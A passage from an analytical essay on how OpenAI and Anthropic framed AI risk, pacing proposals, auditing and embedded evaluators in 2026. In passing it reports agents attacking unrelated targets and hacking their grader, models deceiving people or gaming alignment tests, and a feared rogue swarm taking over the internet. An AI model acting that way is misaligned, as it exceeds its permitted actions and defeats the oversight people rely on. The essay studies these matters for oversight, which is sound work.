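In mid-September, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that the president and Congress were not acting on the industry's increasingly urgent warnings. By 24 October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that members of both parties wanted the executives to stop talking and build their products safely. They complained that the companies alternated between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in a single appearance.

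Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said the industry was "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to show the public AI's value. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had written to Amodei that month objecting to his "panic-inducing commentary". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, objected that executives such as Altman want the world to accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, urged his party to make an issue of the industry's political money. A year earlier, Yann LeCun had accused Murphy of falling for an Anthropic warning.

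No message could satisfy all the critics. If Amodei said less about catastrophe to please Moreno, Khanna would have more reason to suspect a billionaire of playing down the danger. Politicians also have their own motives. Curi reports that many Democrats see the executives' gaffes as an easy way to win votes.

The complaint about disclosure is more serious because it concerns what Anthropic left unsaid. Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September and did not mention incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials on Thursday 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. One official told Curi, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. Companies say the government's reporting process is unclear.

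Regulators told Curi they could not tell whether the companies published on Friday nights and weekends to soften damaging news before a share sale or because their staff were inexperienced. The timing of this post proves little, since a company that informs the government on a Thursday might naturally inform the public on Friday. The earlier silence is harder to excuse, because Anthropic had called in June for a law requiring prompt incident reporting and could have told the president's staff that a review was under way.

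Anthropic added to the confusion by drafting a federal bill that would have overridden state AI laws, a step it had broadly opposed. The bill's definition of a catastrophe as an incident that causes at least 50 deaths drew a backlash, although California and other states already use similar thresholds. Anthropic's head of public affairs then backed away from parts of the bill. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, called OpenAI's proposals vague and said the company's real aim was to stop states from regulating. OpenAI answered that it had engaged with both parties and was talking to people around the country about AI's benefits.

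Curi advised the chief executives to "do less". Two days later Anthropic published its prospectus, and in November Amodei wrote another long essay on pacing.

### Why one warning softened while another grew louder

In the months before the planned share sales, the executives became vaguer or more hopeful about jobs and more insistent about the risk of losing control of AI.

| 2026 | About jobs | About losing control of AI |
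|---|---|---|
| January | Amodei repeats the forecast for half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Amodei says humanity "needs to wake up" |
| May | Amodei invokes the Jevons paradox; Altman says he was wrong | Little change |
| June | Amodei warns of lasting job loss, without a figure | Amodei asks for power to block dangerous models; both companies sharpen their warnings about recursive self-improvement |
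| September | Little change | Amodei calls for an industry-wide slowdown |
| October | Little change | Anthropic's prospectus warns of existential risk |

Public hostility explains the softer talk about jobs but not the continued warnings about extinction. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* connects the change on jobs with consumers' growing dislike of AI and the expected share sales. Executives who wanted to calm the public would have spoken less about extinction too. In September Axios reported that the companies were already in a "full panic" over public opinion before people inside Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity within the decade.

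The share sales could explain almost any pattern. A forecast that AI will replace millions of workers implies an enormous market for it, so a company trying to raise its share price had a reason to keep making the forecast. It also had a reason to stop, because angry voters might tax the company or block its data centres. Legal advice is a more specific explanation. Before a share sale, lawyers would want executives to avoid numerical forecasts that could prove wrong and to disclose every serious danger, which fits both the omission of the 50% figure and the contents of the prospectus. Legal advice does not explain why Amodei kept writing essays that no securities law required.

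A theory of regulatory capture predicts both changes. Warnings about lost control support testing rules that the largest companies can afford, whereas warnings about jobs invite taxes on them. A selfish company would therefore keep warning about lost control and stop warning about jobs. OpenAI's record fits this prediction on jobs but not on regulation, which it has mostly tried to avoid. Anthropic asked for the testing rules but also volunteered to pay the taxes.

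New evidence would also explain both changes, and it fits the timing best. Unemployment stayed low, while Claude Mythos Preview showed its hacking abilities in April and, by August, both companies had disclosed that their models had gone rogue (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026). In June, Amodei cited Mythos as proof that the risks had arrived and that disclosure laws were no longer enough. By the summer, anyone who based their opinions on events would have worried less about unemployment and more about control. This explanation is weakest for OpenAI in April, when its executives called for a more positive message before much had changed.

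The two changes may also have had separate causes. Unpopularity may have led OpenAI to soften what it said about jobs, while the summer's break-ins may have led everyone to speak more harshly about control. Employment data will help settle whether the explanation about jobs is right. Kaymak's findings, published in November, suggest that young people in exposed occupations are having more trouble finding work. If such findings accumulate, an executive who became more hopeful in May because the labour market looked healthy should become more worried, and should say so even when they have shares to sell.

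## How companies respond to one another's announcements

AI companies also change their messages in response to one another. A company can present itself as the better alternative to a rival, attack the rival's honesty or motives, or take the same position or make the same promise as the rival. OpenAI and Anthropic did all of these in 2026, sometimes in a single statement.

Matching announcements are the hardest to interpret. When two companies say the same thing within days of each other, one may have copied the other, both may have reacted to the same event, or both may have held the view for years.

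### Contrast and attack

In February 2026, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials in which people ask a chatbot for personal advice and get a sales pitch. The commercials end by promising that Claude will stay free of advertising. OpenAI had recently said it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and viewers could easily tell which competitor Anthropic meant. Altman admitted that he had laughed, but he called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had promised not to mix advertisements into answers that way. He also accused Anthropic of wanting to control how people use AI.

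Altman attacked Anthropic again in April. The company had just limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, and Amodei had repeated his concern about a "serious employment crisis". Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*, and added that doomerism had not helped. He may have honestly doubted Anthropic's claims at the time, but his charge looks weaker now. Outside testers confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about Mythos, and OpenAI later paused work on its own Astra model over the same kind of hacking ability, then released it first to a limited group, much as Anthropic had done.

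In an April memo to staff, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, described Anthropic's story as "built on fear" and restrictions, accused the company of wanting to leave AI in the hands of a few elites, and contrasted this with OpenAI's positive message. She also claimed that Anthropic was inflating its annualised revenue by $8 billion. Platformer explained that Anthropic counts the share of sales it later pays to cloud partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI leaves out Microsoft's share, and that accounting rules allow both methods. Anthropic had just reported annualised revenue of $30 billion, compared with OpenAI's last figure of $25 billion, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to belittle Anthropic.

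Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replied that OpenAI's leaders should "stop caricaturing Anthropic", because this encouraged tribalism when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety. Altman and Dresser know the industry better than most critics, but they also gain when customers distrust Anthropic. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because Anthropic profits from them should discount these attacks for the same reason. The attacks were also risky for OpenAI, since people who come to see warnings as marketing may see OpenAI's warnings that way too.

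### The statements of June 2026

In early June Anthropic published a statement on recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI published its own the following Monday. Their main proposals were similar. Anthropic suggested a global system for temporarily suspending frontier development, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI suggested an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary". The Star reported that Anthropic's condition was widely thought to be almost impossible to meet any time soon.

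The companies differed in tone. OpenAI presented AI that can do research as a goal and compared the necessary precautions to the seatbelts, speed limits and driving licences that followed the car. Anthropic warned more openly about losing control. Its co-founder Jack Clark said people would want the option to "put your foot on the brake".

Most of what OpenAI said repeated its own earlier positions rather than copying Anthropic. In 2023 it had already called for an international authority modeled on the United Nations nuclear watchdog. Its prediction that recursive self-improvement would arrive by March 2028 used the same date Altman had set in October 2025 as the target for a fully automated AI researcher. Anthropic's statement may have influenced when OpenAI spoke, but both companies were also preparing to sell shares, which gave them a reason to explain themselves that month.

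Neither proposal required a company to do anything until others agreed. Both companies went on releasing new models about every four to six weeks.

### Calls for pacing before Amodei's essay

Amodei's September essay made the phrase "pacing the frontier" famous, but employees of several AI companies had already used it as the title of their July petition, which Amodei linked to. OpenAI also used the word "pacing" before he did, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which it posted on 18 August. OpenAI gave two reasons for stronger precautions: its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability. The same day, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety.

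OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). According to a paraphrase in *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that the problem needed international coordination. Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that on the same day as this call for a slowdown, OpenAI reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day worked by a human, a measure of how much AI had sped up the company's own work.

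On 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position may lose less by slowing its research, since it can use some of its research computers to serve paying customers.

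Anthropic had already made a conditional proposal for a global suspension. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that the company had also called in June for binding audits of frontier models.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. One of his two reasons for changing his mind about speed was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Amodei cited Pachocki's post as evidence that this was happening across the industry.

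The second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet by turning other people's computers into a network it controlled. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He added that less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

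Amodei did not ask companies to halt training. His plan for pacing had three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, including an office, a badge and a laptop. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, so Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver.
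3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes levels within the third step. Amodei thought countries could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

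Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. He thought the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them, and compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thought researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. A sceptic can point out that Anthropic also had more to gain from a slowdown in 2026, when it was one of the leaders, than in 2023, when it was catching up. Amodei's explanation can at least be checked, because it implies that the extra time should produce better alignment research.

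Altman replied within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote (reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, called the evaluators "a great idea" and promised to do the same. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, observed that two of the largest AI companies had publicly made a common commitment within a day.

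Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote only "Dario is right", which committed him to nothing. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres.

It would be as fair to say that Amodei matched OpenAI on pacing in general as the reverse, since OpenAI had paused some training in August and its chief scientist had called for a slowdown six days before Amodei's essay. The evaluators are a clearer case of matching, because Altman credited the idea to Anthropic and adopted it on the same terms, "employee-like access". Outsiders can trace a specific copied detail to its source, but usually not a position as general as caution.

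Altman also distinguished OpenAI from Anthropic. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that, in a longer statement, Altman warned against both losing control of AI and letting a few entities concentrate its power. The second warning recalls Dresser's complaint about elites. Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver, but Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one, or for legislation, before working on safety.

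Altman said openly that the shift towards safety was worth the cost because it would maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026)). A company can want that confidence because it wants customers or because it wants the public to be safe, and his remark is consistent with both motives.

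### Trump's rejection and the sceptics

The US government had already refused to slow down. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, because China would not. On 13 September, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*).

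The president's hostility made it harder to support pacing than it had been on Saturday. Grech wrote on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position since. But Altman did not withdraw his promise about evaluators, and the White House later became less hostile to some of these ideas. By November Amodei could cite a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. He could also cite an American agreement with China to set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

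Other critics questioned the companies' motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. None of the three steps mentions open-source models, though strict limits on capability could eventually affect them. The column *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) states a different suspicion in its title, and its summary line suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models "may not be the best sales pitch".

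David Sacks set out the commercial explanation in more detail in a post that the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) quotes with approval. He argued that a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous lawsuits, and that customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. After the Hugging Face attack, he wrote, it was "simply good business" for OpenAI and Anthropic to trade some power for reliability. He told them to slow down if they wanted to, and to stop pretending they needed permission to "form a cartel".

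Sacks is probably right that self-interest explains some of the caution. A company doesn't need to fear extinction to delay a model that attacks strangers' computers, because such a model is a poor product. But customers pay for models that are reliable for them and have less reason to pay for protecting everyone else, and no court can fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the company that caused it. A company might therefore want to be more careful than the market rewards, but fear doing so alone. An honest company in that position would ask for permission to coordinate, but so would companies that wanted a cartel. The terms of an agreement would help distinguish them. Limits on dangerous training runs that outsiders can inspect serve safety, whereas an agreement on prices or customers would serve only the companies.

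### The proposals of 30 November

On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documents should be required before any company continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. This was a stronger position than in August, but it was not yet a firm commitment, since OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

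In October, Altman explained to employees three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The newsletter predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

On 30 November both companies published new proposals. In the second part of his essay, Amodei called for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also announced the delays at Anthropic that AI forecasters found modest.

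In OpenAI's post, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety grew. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going on, and the first check would cover how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI also decided to publish the change over time in its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as a step towards a common yardstick. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the post does not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it.

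Because the two proposals came out on the same day, neither company could have written its proposal in response to the other's. The October discussions better explain the similarity. If the companies were already talking about how to pace development, their positions could converge without either reacting to the other's public statements. Outsiders who see only the announcements may mistake the result of a negotiation for imitation.

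### The "race to the top"

Amodei thinks a company can improve its rivals' behaviour by giving them a reason to copy its responsible practices. He calls this a "race to the top", and says the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits choose a company because of a responsible practice, its rivals adopt the practice to avoid losing more recruits. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks the mechanism works best for the leading company but also works for one that is behind.

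Amodei's theory does not require rivals to be sincere, because a company that cares only about its reputation will still copy a practice if copying brings in enough talent or business. The danger is that the rival will copy only the part that recruits can see. In an invented example, a safety practice attracts recruits worth $80 million a year to a rival. The full practice costs $50 million, and a token version costs $5 million.

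| What the rival does | Net gain if recruits can tell the difference | Net gain if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the full practice | $30 million | $30 million |
| Adopts a token version | −$5 million | $75 million |
| Ignores the practice | 0 | 0 |

The selfish rival adopts the full practice if recruits can tell it from a token version, and otherwise announces the practice and does very little. With these figures, the full practice is more profitable only if recruits see through the token version more than 56% of the time. A race to the top therefore depends on people who can check what a company does, and recruits may be better at this than the public because they know the field and have friends at several companies.

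Amodei's evidence for the mechanism is his own experience of recruiting, and he does not name the practices or the companies that copied them. Mowshowitz likes the idea but sees a flaw in the signal. Applicants to Anthropic have to show that they fit its culture, so they may name a practice that had little to do with their choice, and the rival may then overestimate how much recruits care about it. Amodei's request to new employees adds to this problem, since they are passing on a message that their new boss asked them to deliver. Better evidence would come from the rivals, such as records showing that a company changed a policy after losing candidates over it.

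Anthropic's safety framework is the example with the most public evidence. In a statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic wrote that its 2023 policy was the first of its kind and that more than 16 frontier companies had since committed to follow safety plans. That order of events fits a race to the top. But Britain and South Korea gathered 16 of those commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so some companies may have been responding to pressure from governments rather than from potential recruits. Stelling and colleagues gave the plans low scores, which suggests that companies copied the practice of publishing a plan more readily than the precautions.

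Companies can also copy each other in backing away from commitments. Four leading companies have now weakened or dropped their commitments to pause. Each reversal made the next one less embarrassing, because the company could point to rivals that had done the same.

### Words and practice

OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, and several times one has acted first and the other has later done something similar. The table shows how far the second company went in each case.

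| Position or practice | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI published one in December 2023 |
| Limiting access to a model because of its hacking abilities | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI criticised the decision, then limited access to Astra in September |
| Slowing frontier training | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic called for a slowdown in September and announced a delay in November |
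| Giving evaluators employee-like access | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI promised it the same day and announced agreements in November |

In all four cases the second company eventually backed its words with action, though it may not have been copying the first. OpenAI limited access to Astra after its own tests showed how capable the model was, and Anthropic's delay came after a summer in which AI had advanced quickly and agents had misbehaved at several companies. Only the promise about evaluators can be traced with any confidence to a rival's announcement.

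The sequence on hacking abilities also shows that public attacks do not reliably predict what a company will do. OpenAI took a similar precaution five months after Altman's criticism in April. Public agreement can be equally misleading, because a company could match a rival's essay on pacing and still work against the law proposed in it. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, responded to the September warnings by recalling the technology industry's long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

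OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores gives its rivals something specific to copy. The scores could reveal how quickly a company's models are improving, which competitors would like to know. If Anthropic and Google published comparable figures, they would give up some secrecy to help outsiders see when a model was approaching an agreed limit, whereas they could praise OpenAI's openness without giving up anything.

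## What makes a company's safety claim credible

Recruits can sometimes tell a real safety practice from a token one because they have friends inside the company. The public usually cannot, since most safety claims concern things that outsiders never see, such as how thoroughly a company tested a model or how often its agents disobeyed. Experiments can show what makes people trust a company, but not whether the company deserves that trust. Only someone with access to the facts, such as an auditor, a candid employee or a court, can find that out.

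### An experiment on trust in AI companies

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked 600 people in Singapore to grade descriptions of unnamed, imaginary AI companies. Each description gave the company one of three levels on each of five traits, so there were 243 possible companies. Each participant graded 40 of them in February 2024. The researchers discarded each participant's first 13 grades as practice, which left 16,200 grades.

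The table shows how much each level raised a company's grade compared with the lowest level of the same trait.

| Trait | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explains nothing about how its AI works | Explains some of it: +0.87 | Explains it fully: +1.82 |
| Benevolence | Has no vision of AI's benefits to society and ignores customers' feedback | Has the vision but ignores feedback: +0.69 | Has the vision and uses feedback: +1.52 |
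| Standards | Follows only its own rules | Follows national industry standards: +0.47 | Follows international ones: +0.62 |
| Training data | A little, from public sources | A lot, from public sources: +0.43 | A little, designed for the task: +0.02 |
| Technical performance | Copes with standard situations | Copes with some complex ones: +0.12 | Copes with many complex ones: +0.14 |

A company at the lowest level on every trait received a grade of about 2.9. The paper does not give the range of the scale, so the effects are most useful for comparing the traits. Full explanations raised the grade about 13 times as much as the best technical performance did. Combining full explanations with the highest level of benevolence raised the grade further. The researchers took this as a sign that people believe what a company says when its actions support it.

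Participants then chose between pairs of companies that were average except for one trait each. When both companies had a strength, participants chose the one that fully explained its technology in 72% of comparisons, and the one with the best technical performance in 38%. When both had a weakness, they chose a company that followed only its own rules in 40% of comparisons, almost as rarely as one that explained nothing (37%). Outside standards therefore seem to matter most when a company lacks them.

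The technical performance trait described how many situations the AI could handle, not how much harm it might do, so its low score does not mean that people care little about safety. The experiment also did not test responses to warnings, because none of the imaginary companies issued one.

More worryingly, participants had greater trust in companies because of explanations they had never read. The descriptions said only that a company "provides full explanations", and Prissé and colleagues suggest that people may count on others to judge the details. If so, a company could earn trust by publishing a long technical report, even if no expert could check it.

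### What outside auditors add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that openness alone cannot justify trust in a frontier AI company, because some details have to stay secret and others mean little to non-experts. The company has a reason to present its information favourably, and most outside critics, who have no such reason, lack that information. An auditor with access to confidential material could have both the knowledge and the independence.

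One economic argument for audits is that a careful company spends more on safety than a careless one that makes the same claims. If customers cannot tell the two apart, the careful company bears the extra cost without any extra reward. An audit lets customers see the difference, so it can make a safety claim expensive to fake.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, though they think the top two are not yet feasible. At the first level, the best that AI companies offered in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. Only the highest level would let auditors rule out serious deception. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including three that now have staff inside Anthropic or OpenAI, so they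 stand to gain if demand for audits grows.

Other industries have relied on auditors for much longer, and their record shows that hiring one is not enough. Some of the best evidence comes from a two-year experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

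For half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited later polluted less. Because the researchers made the changes together, it is unclear from the experiment which one mattered most.

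The Gujarat results are about whether audits are accurate, not whether anyone believes them. The study of cigarette makers and charities by Yoon and colleagues is more relevant to belief, since students thought better of a company when they learned of its good deeds from an independent source. Neither study involved AI, and the companies in the Singapore experiment were imaginary. None of this research tested whether people believe a real safety claim by OpenAI or Anthropic more when an auditor supports it.

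### METR's work inside Anthropic

On 15 October, a month after Amodei promised to embed evaluators in the company, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) introduced the first team, from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It would instead let evaluators see the material and report their conclusions.

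METR has six employees at Anthropic, using its equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

The first large test of this arrangement was a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no money.

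METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the improvement were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and someone worried about an AI race would share it, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's lead. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and had the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed evidence, so readers at least know that evidence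 is missing.

The assessment also revealed that Anthropic's public and private reports differed. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

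Anthropic's best estimate was below 2, so the public version was not clearly false. But it left out the uncertainty, and "about 2" would have been more informative than "not yet 2". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders with only the public report could hardly have made either comparison.

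An evaluator can also show that a company has reached the right conclusion on weak evidence. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion based on that evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its wording. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in an important field.

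Some critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only powers that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

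METR's published criticisms are some evidence that friendship has not made it lenient, but they do not answer the complaint about Anthropic's power over it. Anthropic invited METR and could ask it to leave, whereas factories in Gujarat's reformed system could not choose their auditors. METR takes no payment, which removes one source of pressure, but it still has a reason to avoid a serious quarrel if it wants to keep its access. METR has so far judged the risks to be low, so nobody has seen what would happen if it concluded that Anthropic should stop.

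An evaluator may also have too little to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies seldom make standardised claims that someone could clearly prove or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model may score well on alignment tests because it learned in training to game them. An evaluator can confirm that the company ran a test and reported the score correctly, even if the score is weak evidence that the model is safe.

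### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of "employee-like access". Later that month OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which asks for time to fix any problems before the assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November it named its first four partners in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task:

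- Apollo Research, which studies AI deception, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
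- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Three of the arrangements are public in enough detail to compare. Their terms come from METR's account of its work at Anthropic, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

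| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 11 weeks for the first assessment | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks, from early December |
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
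| What evaluators may reveal about the limits | That the company removed material, and whether findings depended on it | How removals affected the conclusions, and any refusal to confirm what staff said | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether removals affected the conclusions |
| Other restrictions | None announced | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

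OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay is sensible when a report describes a flaw that attackers could exploit, and security researchers routinely give companies time to fix such flaws. It is harder to justify when assessors find that the company has misled people.

The restriction on internal models could hide what the public most needs to know. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an unreleased OpenAI model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive an uncensored report, but not the public. The rule about employees also makes it harder to expose a false claim, since a worried engineer's account may be the only evidence. If OpenAI declined to confirm that account, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had refused, but not what the engineer had said.

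These limits should make a favourable report less reassuring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener is 80% sure a company's safety claim is true, and that evaluators never dispute a true claim. If evaluators would catch a false claim 70% of the time, a favourable report should raise the listener's confidence to 93%. If restrictions cut that rate to 20%, the same report should raise the listener's confidence to only 83%.

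The pilot has already cast doubt on Altman's promise that OpenAI would give "employee-like" access. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to that. It must ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed material, and OpenAI approves the staff who take part. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge.

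OpenAI may still keep the promise, because it and Transluce intend to arrange a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. It also agreed to let its assessors describe the limits of their work, which a company that wanted only the appearance of scrutiny would have had good reason to refuse. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights an essential part of the deal.

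Goodfire's position is more ambiguous. Mowshowitz thinks its work closely resembles a contractor's, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. That suggests some independence, but a company that OpenAI might buy is not the most obvious choice to judge OpenAI.

### Disclosures of misbehaving agents

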